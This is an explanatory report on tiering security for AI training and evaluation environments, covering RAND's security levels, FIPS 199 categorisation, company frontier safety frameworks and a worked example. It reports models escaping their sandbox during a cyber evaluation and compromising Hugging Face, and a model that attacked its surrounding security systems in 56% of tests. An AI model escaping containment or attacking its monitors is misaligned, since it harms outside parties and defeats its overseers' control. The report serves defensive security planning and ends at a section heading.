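# Securing AI training and evaluation environments according to project sensitivity

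## What a model development environment contains and who threatens it

A model development environment consists of the computers, networks, storage, software services and workplaces a company uses to train, test and study an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its public release or separately from it. Its most valuable contents are usually the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The environment also holds unpublished research methods, private data, passwords and keys, and increasingly models that can break into computer systems.

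Some projects are more dangerous than others. One job may adjust a small model that anyone can download, while the next job on the same machines trains an unreleased flagship model. Developers can therefore sort projects into tiers. Each tier is a class of environment with a fixed set of protections. A project's tier depends on its sensitivity, which is how much harm would follow if someone stole, altered or misused the project's assets, or if its model acted outside its permitted limits. Each individual protection is a security control, whether it is a locked cage around a server rack or a rule about who approves a download.

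### One model from pretraining to internal use

A large language model is first pretrained, which means it learns patterns from an enormous body of data. This stage uses the most computing power and runs on a cluster of thousands of specialised chips joined by a fast internal network. A job scheduler assigns workloads, such as training runs and experiments, to machines in the cluster. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which describes the company's own research systems, names Kubernetes as the scheduler, running on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Storage servers hold the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at intervals so that a hardware fault does not erase all of the run's progress. One run produces many checkpoints, and the later ones are nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model.

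The training code starts on researchers' laptops. A build system combines it with outside software from a package repository and produces the program that the cluster runs. The code contains the company's methods, and the build system holds secrets that let it change the cluster, which is why OpenAI restricts who may create or start its infrastructure pipelines. Attackers often start with the laptop, which holds the researcher's login. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), traces the breach of the password company LastPass to a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's vendor had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

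The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The cluster now has to run the model as well as train it, so the machines that update the weights continually send new copies to the machines that generate attempts. Many tasks also have the model write and execute code, which calls for a sandbox, an environment that prevents the code from reaching other systems. The new assets at this stage are the tasks and the graders. They resemble ordinary test scripts, but they define what the model learns to do, so a person who secretly edited a grader could change the finished model without opening its weights file.

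Evaluation measures what the model can do and how it behaves, often on dangerous subjects. Testers may want a version without the usual refusals, because refusals reveal little about the model's capabilities. The environment can then contain a more dangerous model than the one released to the public, along with the test questions, answer keys and results. Cyber evaluations add hacking tools and replica networks to use them on. Outside contractors often take part, using accounts and laptops that the company does not manage.

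Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings to find out why it produced a given output. They record activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes, and sometimes change them partway through the computation to see the effect. A chat window doesn't show activations, so these researchers need software that can access the weights directly. Their results are also sensitive, because knowing which internal features make a model refuse a request can help someone remove the refusals. RAND has no separate category for this work, but the closest is its "research environment", which covers experiments on trained large models.

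Staff use the model inside the company, often well before customers can. It writes code, searches internal documents and starts experiments. It needs credentials for this work, which may also give it access to the code repository and scheduler used to build the next model.

RAND ranks the weights first among these assets because they cost far more to produce than to use. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) once somebody has the weights. A thief also needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure fixed before training, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. Weights are easier to guard than unpublished methods because a company can keep them on a few servers. *Securing AI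 Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that unpublished methods spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

### Theft, tampering and models that exceed their limits

Theft is the harm that security specialists have studied most. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a rival that buys stolen weights avoids spending the billions of dollars that the most powerful models now cost, and the weights run without the safeguards that the developer applies to its commercial product. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could also strip out the safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale.

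Defenders have one advantage here because model weights are large and take time to transfer. RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes in 2024. Egress, the transfer of data out of an environment, takes a little over two hours for a single terabyte at one gigabit per second. Capping the connection at ten megabits per second extends that to about nine days, which gives monitoring staff time to notice. An air gap, the absence of any connection to outside networks, closes this route in principle, but attackers have crossed air gaps in practice, and RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks as a method of attack.

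Tampering does not require moving data out of the environment. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as secret interference with a system's development to influence its behaviour, for example by inserting hidden code that gives somebody unauthorised control. The attacker needs write access to something upstream of the finished model, such as a training file, a grader, a software package or a checkpoint. Access that permits copying often permits tampering too. RAND cites the attack on Google that became public in 2010, in which the intruders could alter source code, according to *Wired*.

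Either harm can come from an insider, someone with legitimate access who misuses it, whether by choice or because they were coerced or deceived. A model can also act outside its permitted limits without any human attacker. It already runs code inside the environment as part of its normal work, and it may hold credentials. If the sandbox has a flaw, the model may escape through it while pursuing its assigned task. This happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Defences against theft look for outsiders coming in and large files going out. A model's escape may involve neither, so a company cannot assume that strong protection of its weights also confines its models.

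### Why a research cluster is hard to lock down

A server that answers customers' requests runs one program, which takes in text and returns text. Engineers have reviewed the program, and it changes on a schedule. Security staff can list every process and connection the server needs and block the rest.

The software running on a research cluster changes from day to day. OpenAI named the diversity and rapid change of its workloads as the distinctive security difficulty, and any fixed list of permitted programs would go stale within days. Automatic alarms that look for departures from normal behaviour are also less reliable, because a researcher who copies a huge checkpoint at two in the morning to try out an idea may be behaving normally.

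Researchers also need broad access, though how broad is debatable. RAND argues that most work with weights does not require free access to the whole file, so a narrow interface could let people use the weights without being able to copy them. This is plausible for evaluation and routine fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset). It is much less plausible for interpretability research, which studies the model's internals, or for the engineers who write the training program.

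A research cluster is easier to isolate than a product server, which customers must be able to reach over the internet at any hour. At its highest security level, RAND would keep weights on a completely isolated network except for production use. But a company has more trouble restricting what people do once they are inside a research cluster. OpenAI described a compromise in 2024. The network refused outgoing connections except to approved destinations, access to sensitive storage required more than one approver and expired after a set time, and the company allowed exceptions where other controls could compensate.

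### RAND's attackers and security levels

The protection an environment needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND based its framework on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff members of frontier AI companies and six national security officials. The framework sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. These range from an amateur's attack (OC1) to a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states (OC5), with up to about 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of as much as $1 billion.

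RAND then lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers, armed break-ins and military takeover. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming the target was an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND placed controls against each vector in the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1, then adjusted the results after further rounds of consultation. Eight of the vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company needs to plan for them if it expects attacks from a foreign intelligence service rather than only from criminals.

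Each score covers one operation, but attackers try more than once, so a company with many enemies can still face a high risk of a successful attack when the score is low. If one attempt in twenty succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of forty succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five attackers, and each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

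| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks (OC1) | Multifactor login, minimal permissions, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists: skilled individuals, and capable groups making low-priority attacks (OC2) | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; encryption keys in a management system; logs of all sensitive actions; outside security reviews |
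| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Central weight storage on dedicated devices; interfaces that resist copying; approval by several people; an insider-threat programme; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | Isolated weight storage; hardware limits on output rate; confidential computing; occasional integrity tests of employees; four independent layers |
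| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; formal verification of key hardware; in-house or extremely reliable suppliers; eight independent layers |

Confidential computing, in the SL4 row, means hardware that protects data even while a processor is working on it. The definition of SL5 is more cautious than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attacker's operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable because several of its components did not yet exist as products.

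The framework is a benchmark written by outsiders, and companies receive no certificate for meeting it. RAND calls it "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects security teams to adapt it. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over the details of SL3. Above that they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The table's entries for SL4 and SL5 therefore rest on much weaker consensus than those for SL1 and SL2. The framework also covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It does not address the poisoning of training data or a model that exceeds its limits, so a statement that a company "is at SL3" does not cover its defenses against either.

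### The public record of breaches

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light between then and early December 2026. The introduction to RAND's report, however, counts at least one and arguably two cases in which a leading model of its day leaked permanently, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral, a French developer, in 2024. The two accounts differ largely in wording, since a leak does not require a break-in.

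Three incidents in 2026 exposed AI developers' source code or gave outsiders access to a model, and two of them involved a contractor's access or a mistake. In one, outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos, an Anthropic model then open only to selected companies. According to Bloomberg's reporting, relayed in TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, they guessed its online location from information exposed in a breach at Mercor, a training-data company, and used access that one of them had through contract work. They used the model, but the account does not describe them taking its weights. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Anthropic also accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 source code files for about three hours. In September, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to reach OpenAI's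 private code, in what International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes as security testing.

In distillation, a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs and so copies some of its abilities. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* recounts that senior American officials called this "stealing" in July 2026, in a dispute over the Chinese model Kimi K3. RAND lists distillation among its attack vectors, but it is hard to count as an attack on the development environment, because the copier never obtains the weights and isolating a training cluster would not prevent it.

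A lack of known thefts is weak evidence of security. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. The public record of containment failures has a similar gap. In July 2026 KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that public disclosure of these failures was not mandatory and that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed any.

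On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. However, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, also said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). According to the same article, Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its measures would not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques. If these accounts are right, the companies' defences do little to explain why there is no known theft by a state.

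### Why one level cannot serve every project

A company that applied SL5 to all its work would probably stop much of its research or, more likely, drive its staff to find ways around the rules. SL5 would mean supervised access for every person, hardware with most of its communication disabled, and a refusal to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault. Rosen also expects the stronger measures to slow development. For a researcher trying an idea on a small public model, these conditions would bring no benefit, since, as RAND observes, there is no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download.

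Applying a low security level everywhere would underprotect the most sensitive projects. SL2 suits a great deal of ordinary research, but its threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Any disgruntled employee with the right login could steal the flagship model's weights. Using SL3 for everything would burden small experiments with controls they do not need and still leave the most dangerous model unprotected against a capable state.

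Different levels for different assets avoid both problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 because it thinks the weights are more likely to be targeted. However, incorrect configuration is one of the 38 attack vectors on RAND's list, and every additional tier adds settings to get wrong, which is a reason to keep the number of tiers small. Assets also move between tiers. A less secure second copy of sensitive data is another vector on the list, and one forgotten checkpoint in a low tier can undo the protection around the original. Every copy of an asset therefore has to be protected at that asset's level, wherever in the company it is used.

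## Rating the sensitivity of a project

Each project needs a tier before its first job runs on the cluster. A laboratory can choose one in six steps:

1. List the project's assets, including those it will produce.
2. Rate the harm that would follow if each asset leaked, if somebody altered it, or if it became unavailable.
3. Rate the harm the model itself could do, given its dangerous capabilities and the tools it can use.
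4. Assign a tier from these ratings.
5. Name an owner who answers for the rating.
6. Set a review date, and list the events that would bring the review forward.

The first two steps follow a method that American federal agencies have used for two decades. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's technical standards agency, defines the ratings in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or FIPS 199. *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008) explains how to apply them. The method covers all federal information except classified material and national security systems, and private companies may also use it. It predates AI models that can act on their own, so step 3 has to come from elsewhere.

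### Listing the assets

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for stopping attacks by the most capable states, names four kinds of critical asset. These are the most capable models, the research and software that would help an adversary build comparable ones, the inputs an attacker could poison, and the outputs a rival could use to distil or reverse-engineer a model. A project team can go through the four in turn. In a reinforcement learning project, for example, the inputs include the tasks and graders, and the outputs include every recorded attempt.

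Passwords, encryption keys and network settings belong on the list too. FIPS 199 requires them to have the same level of protection as the most sensitive information on their system.

Some projects produce sensitive assets that nobody planned. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of Astra, a then-unreleased model, on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web-page code. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Evaluation logs that contain such flaws are valuable to attackers until the software's maintainers fix them.

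The list can also be too detailed. Rating every checkpoint file separately would take too long, though a single rating for all "model data" would not show which data needs more protection. Stine and colleagues sort the federal government's unclassified work into fewer than 200 types of information. A laboratory can usually treat the checkpoints of one training run as one asset and give them all the final checkpoint's rating.

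### FIPS 199 and the high-water mark

In the second step, raters consider the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each asset. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the asset, and it is lost if someone steals model weights. Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed the asset, and it is lost if someone tampers with a grader. Availability means that authorised people can reach the asset when they need it, and it is lost if a cluster stops working.

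Each property gets a rating of low if its loss would have a limited effect, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. Serious effects include significant financial loss and harm to people short of death or life-threatening injury. Severe or catastrophic effects include major financial loss and loss of life.

The same kind of data can need different sensitivity ratings depending on its context. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft of a revised guide, gives the example of three lists of names, addresses and telephone numbers: one of newsletter subscribers, one of people who have applied for retirement benefits, and one of undercover police officers. Similarly, an AI laboratory's logs of a chat model's answers may be harmless when the questions are about cooking and dangerous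 when they are about pathogens.

Raters should ignore existing safeguards when they judge the harm, as Stine and colleagues do by rating it independently of any measures that would lessen the effects of a breach. Otherwise, if a team gives its weights a low rating because the cluster is well protected, that rating becomes a reason to remove the protection.

Most systems hold several types of information. For each property, the system takes the highest rating of anything it holds, which is called the "high-water mark". NIST illustrates the rule with a power plant that supplies a military base. The plant's control system holds sensor data, which is rated "not applicable" for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. It also holds routine office records, which are rated low for all three. The system is therefore rated low for confidentiality and high for the other two. The managers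 then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a leak of the system's own settings could do more harm than a leak of either type of data.

Stine and colleagues apply the rule a second time to get one overall rating. The system's rating for each property is the highest rating any of its assets has for that property, and its overall rating is the highest of these three ratings. The power plant's overall rating is high. They justify this second step on the grounds that losing one property usually leads to losing the others. In an AI laboratory, for instance, an intruder who reads an administrator's password can then alter training data and shut down machines.

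*Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), an instruction from the American Committee on National Security Systems, stops after the first application and keeps the three ratings separate. According to the committee, separate ratings show more exactly which controls a system needs and leave less to adjust afterwards.

### Where the federal method fits AI badly

The single overall rating works poorly when availability determines it. A project with no secrets can reach the top category because an outage would be expensive. That may suit a power plant, but the top tier at an AI laboratory consists mainly of barriers against theft and escape. Strict isolation also hampers repairs, so putting a project in that tier to keep it running could make its outages longer.

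The high rating is also too broad, because it covers both major financial loss and loss of life. A frontier developer has many projects whose theft would cause it major financial loss, so the weights of an ordinary commercial chatbot would share a rating with those of a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. *RA-2 Security Categorization*, an entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, partly addresses this by allowing an organisation to divide the three levels more finely.

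NIST's rating method fits AI projects worst in its treatment of running programs. NIST recognises that programs need protection too, but leaves them out of the rating for simplicity, assuming that the information on a system already represents the worst case. That is reasonable for payroll software but fails for an AI model with tools. For example, a researcher might download a public model and give it hacking software and an internet connection. The project would hold no secrets and nobody would miss it if it stopped, but the model could still attack another company. The three properties describe damage to the laboratory's own information, whereas the victim of the July 2026 escape was an outside company, Hugging Face.

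### Adding the model's capabilities and tools

A model's dangerous capabilities raise the confidentiality rating of its weights, because anyone who stole the weights would gain those capabilities. They also require a fourth rating, which covers the harm the model could do by its own actions.

This fourth rating depends on the model's tools as well as its skill. The same model is more dangerous when it can run code, reach the internet, use staff credentials or start training jobs. A sandbox is a safeguard, so raters should assume that it has failed. But they can leave out a tool that the model has never had, as long as the rating expires when anyone adds it.

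In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on its model Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, one level above its rating for earlier models (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The company paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls.

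OpenAI published its rule for individual workloads eleven days later, on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The strictest safeguards apply to every workload that involves Astra or a "cyber model", and to every other workload that is cyber-related. A weaker model practising hacking therefore gets the same protection as Astra summarising a document.

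The July incident shows why the activity matters as well as the model. The agents that compromised Hugging Face were running a cyber evaluation, and OpenAI says that Astra was not involved. A rule that covered only the strongest model would have left that evaluation in a lower tier. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from the same evaluation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker model, tried in 56% of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra never did.

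Astra did not receive a lower rating for its better behaviour. This is sensible because the tests covered particular conditions, and a more capable model could do more damage if it behaved differently elsewhere. Raters should set aside good behaviour in tests for the same reason they set aside safeguards.

OpenAI also set a lower threshold for monitoring. It requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools. The company had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest workloads. Evaluations fall into neither category, so a list of risky workloads can miss the one that causes the next incident.

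OpenAI reported that the strictest level was very expensive and delayed its research. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to environments that met the new standard. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. These are OpenAI's own figures, but a company has little reason to exaggerate how much its safety rules slow it down. The expense and delays help explain why OpenAI did not apply the strictest level to everything.

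Another laboratory could not copy the rule unchanged. OpenAI's announcement did not define "cyber-related", and many ordinary programming tasks involve repairing a security flaw. The rule also covers only cyber risks, so a biological evaluation of a model weaker than Astra would not trigger it. A laboratory that does such work needs an equivalent rule for biology.

### Assigning the tier, the owner and the review date

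The example in the next part uses an invented laboratory with four rating levels. Low and moderate have their FIPS 199 meanings. High covers major financial loss and a limited number of deaths. A new level, extreme, covers mass casualties or the disruption of a country's essential services. The laboratory has four matching tiers, Tier 1 to Tier 4.

A project's tier follows the highest of its ratings for confidentiality, integrity and the model's actions. The availability rating determines how many backups and spare machines the project gets but does not affect its tier. The laboratory records all four ratings because two projects in the same tier may need different additional controls.

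Stine and colleagues' form is a good model for the record. It lists each type of information with its provisional rating, any change to that rating, a sentence explaining the change, and the final result. They also want the file to include the approvals. A reader can then tell years later whether someone considered a moderate rating or just accepted it as the default.

One named person should be responsible for the rating but should not produce it alone. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation designate the models that need SL5 protection, so the company that pays for the protection also decides when it applies. Interests also conflict inside the company, where a project leader who wants quick results has a reason to rate low and a security officer who would be blamed for a theft has a reason to rate high. The invented laboratory has one person from each side rate the project separately.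 If they disagree, a senior manager outside the project decides and records the reason.

Ratings also go out of date. In an example from Stine and colleagues, the confidentiality rating of a contract's details is moderate while the contract runs and may drop to low when it ends. The rating of model weights can rise when tests reveal a new capability and fall when the company publishes them. In *Foundational Security Practices*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends security reviews of systems before first deployment, after significant changes and periodically after that. The same timetable works for reviewing ratings. At an AI laboratory, significant changes include a capability test, a new tool, a new source of data and a decision to release.

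### Five projects at an invented laboratory

The laboratory has five projects under way and has rated them as follows.

| Project | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Model's actions | Tier | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the released chat model | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low | 2 | Before the new version goes out |
| Pretraining the next flagship | Extreme (forecast) | High | High | Low | 4 | First capability test |
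| Reinforcement learning on a cyber-capable model | Extreme | High | Moderate | Extreme | 4 | Monthly, and before any new tool |
| Biological-risk evaluation | High or extreme (disputed) | High | Low | Low | 4 for now | When the results arrive |
| Research on a small open-weight model | Low | Low | Low | Low | 1 | In six months, and before any new tool |

Customers have used the chat model for a year, and freely available models nearly match it. Its weights are still secret, so a theft would cost the laboratory money, but it would give criminals little they could not download. Someone who altered the tuning data could mislead customers, so the integrity rating is moderate. The model answers in text and has no tools. If tuning stopped for a week, customers would keep using the current version.

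The laboratory rates the sensitivity of its flagship model's weights according to the model it expects to have at the end of pretraining. The weights are worthless at first but may become the laboratory's most valuable asset, and moving thousands of machines to a stricter environment halfway through would be very disruptive. The laboratory rates the need for availability as high because an idle cluster wastes a great deal of money. It rates the risk from the model's actions as low because the model has no tools during pretraining.

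The cyber-capable model writes attack code and runs it against practice targets. Anyone who stole the model would have a powerful tool for attacking real systems, and if the sandbox failed, the model's attacks could reach systems outside it. This project and the flagship are both in Tier 4, but they need different protections. The flagship mostly needs barriers against copying, while this project also needs strong containment for the code the model runs. A single overall rating would not show that difference.

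The small open-weight model is already public, so its weights don't need to be kept secret. The low rating applies to the researchers' notes and code, and it would rise if they used the model to test secret methods intended for the flagship. The laboratory has also adopted OpenAI's rule on activities, so a week of hacking exercises would put even this project in Tier 4. That is probably too strict for a model with little hacking ability. The rule's advantage is that staff can apply it before a project starts, because they can tell what the project will do even if they don't know what its model can do.

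The two raters disagreed about the biological-risk evaluation. The laboratory plans to release the model in two months and has removed the refusals from the version being tested. One rater rated confidentiality high. She argued that the questions came from published research and that the model would soon have paying customers, so a theft would resemble the theft of any current commercial model. The other rated it extreme. He pointed out that customers would never get the version without refusals, and that the questions, expert answers and graded attempts would together show a reader which steps of a dangerous procedure are hard and how to get past them. He added that nobody yet knew how much the model could help an attacker, because the evaluation was designed to measure this.

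The manager chose Tier 4 until the results arrive. This will have inconvenienced the evaluators for a few weeks if the first rater is right, but if the second is right, a theft under Tier 3 could have put the model permanently in the wrong hands. If the results show that the model adds little to what a textbook provides, the owner can move the project to Tier 3. The results therefore need protection from tampering, since a forged reassuring result could lower the project's tier and clear a dangerous model for release.

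The five ratings also determine the rating of any equipment the projects share. Stine and colleagues give a network or storage system the highest rating of anything it supports. If all five projects use one job scheduler, the scheduler belongs in Tier 4, so the researchers with the small public model are using Tier 4 equipment.

### Errors in rating

The easiest assets to miss are copies of the weights under other names. A project may produce fine-tuned versions, compressed versions that run on cheaper chips, backups, and smaller models distilled from the large one. Stine and colleagues tell raters to consider "each known variant" of the information, but raters can't consider copies that nobody has recorded. Whenever a training program saves a file of weights, it can also record the name and rating of the model the file came from. The new file then keeps its parent's rating until testing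 shows that a lower one is safe. A distilled model is usually weaker than its parent overall, but it may keep the skill that made the parent dangerous.

Another error is to rate items only one by one when they are more sensitive together. Stine and colleagues warn that information with little sensitivity on its own can become highly sensitive when combined with more information of the same type or with other types that are harmless alone. The size of a model, the mixture of its training data, its learning-rate settings and the number of chips in the cluster may each reveal little, but together they come close to a recipe for training the model. Raters therefore need to assess the shared folder or database as a whole and, if necessary, rate it higher than any single file in it.

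Ratings made before capability tests are guesses, and OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how to handle them. The company tightened its controls on 7 August, when it could not rule out the Critical level, and confirmed that level on 1 September. If it had waited for confirmation, work on Astra could have continued under weaker controls for another 25 days. Acting early did delay research. OpenAI did not restart its large reinforcement learning run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. A laboratory can reduce such delays by forecasting capabilities before training starts, as in the flagship example, and by testing early checkpoints so that it has time to prepare for surprises.

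Rating a project as more sensitive than it is can weaken security. Staff who wait days for permission to run a harmless experiment may copy the data to a laptop, rent machines on a personal account or describe the next project so that it gets a lower rating, and the security team cannot see the work that results. Over-rating also brings people into the top tier who have no need to be near the most dangerous models, and each of them is another possible insider threat. If one kind of project keeps asking for the same exemption and the security team keeps granting it, the rating is probably too high and the owner should review it before the next review is due.

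## Security levels required by company frameworks and by law

Each tier needs a defined set of protections. The invented laboratory could choose its own, but many large developers have published documents that tie a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards around it. These documents are usually called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, covers twelve companies that have one.

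Company frameworks set security levels by model rather than by activity, so a laboratory cannot rely on them alone to decide how much security each project needs. But a framework is a public commitment, and California can now fine a large developer for breaking it.

### From a capability test to a level of protection

A framework starts with a harm, such as a cyberattack that disables a power grid, and describes the capability a model would need to cause it. The company tests its models for that capability. Once a model has it, the company must protect that model at the level the framework states.

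METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer, shows how specific a framework can be about cyberattacks. Its concern is a model that can carry out damaging attacks without human help, for no more than it would cost to hire experts. Nobody can measure that directly, so the template tests whether the model can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer runs quick tests each time the effective computing power behind the model doubles, after each later stage of training, and before it gives the model new tools. Before developing a model that passes the threshold, the developer must meet RAND's SL3 goal for protecting the weights. Before releasing the model, it must also check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities. METR does not endorse these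 particular levels.

Protecting a model before it reaches a threshold is difficult because a test can't show that it has done so until the model exists, and by then its weights are already on the cluster. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses this by setting "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, to flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. An alert prompts a closer look and a response plan. If the model turns out to be far from the critical level, the plan may only be to revise the alert threshold. However, the full assessment is due only before a new model's first release outside the company, and the people running a development environment need to know sooner whether the model has reached a critical level.

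### What four developers require

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It leaves out most rules about misuse by customers, such as those on filtering a chatbot's answers. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard.

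| Developer | Trigger | Required security | When it applies | If the security is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or stronger | No separate rule for development | Anthropic tracks and reports the deviation; no automatic pause |
| Anthropic | Full automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research | Company plan: research into much stronger security, and central logs of critical development work. Advice to the industry: roughly SL4 | Covers models in internal use | Anthropic must delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
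| OpenAI | High capability | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Before release; some security controls sooner | No release |
| OpenAI | Critical capability | The same standard of risk | During development, whatever the release plans | Development may not go on without the safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Critical level for mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Level 2+ | Development and release | Work may continue if the company judges its existing security adequate |
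| Google DeepMind | AI research speeds up substantially | SL3 | Development and release | As above |
| Google DeepMind | Full automation of AI research | SL4 | Development and release | As above |
| Meta | High: release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Stricter access to weights and protection against theft and tampering | Before release | No release until the risk falls to moderate |
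| Meta | Critical: development itself could do so, or release would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stricter access to weights, as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | During development | Development continues only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

Google DeepMind sets requirements most explicitly, assigning a security level to each capability, though it adopts RAND's goals without RAND's lists of controls. Its own addition, Level 2+, builds on SL2 with measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access, a search of the training data for signs of tampering, sandboxes for processing untrusted inputs, and an incident team on duty around the clock.

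Google DeepMind's reasons for stopping at 2+ are debatable. A model that helps people build biological weapons would most help groups with low or medium resources, and Google DeepMind argues that such groups are unlikely to be capable of the kind of theft SL3 should stop. But a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish them, which would give those groups the model too. For cyber capabilities, Google DeepMind accepts that states might want the weights but still sets 2+, because defenders can also automate their work and stricter security would slow innovation. Its framework has only one critical level for cyber, so a model like Astra, which OpenAI placed at its own highest level, would call for 2+ at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind says its actual security may exceed that minimum.

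The levels are higher for models that do AI research, since a thief could use them to build more powerful models. But Google DeepMind can accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If every developer had reached only SL2, the first condition would let a model that warrants SL4 go ahead at SL2. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes level 2+ but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

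Meta's wording is looser. Its table requires protection of the weights without qualification at the High threshold but, oddly, only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable at the more dangerous Critical threshold. This may be because, as Meta says in a later passage, the strict access limits needed at the Critical level are incompatible with active development, which requires a broader team to work with the model. That conflict is real, and Meta would continue development only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. But the table and the later passage set different standards, and a security team could not tell from them how much expense Meta would accept before it stopped.

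### Anthropic's move away from fixed levels

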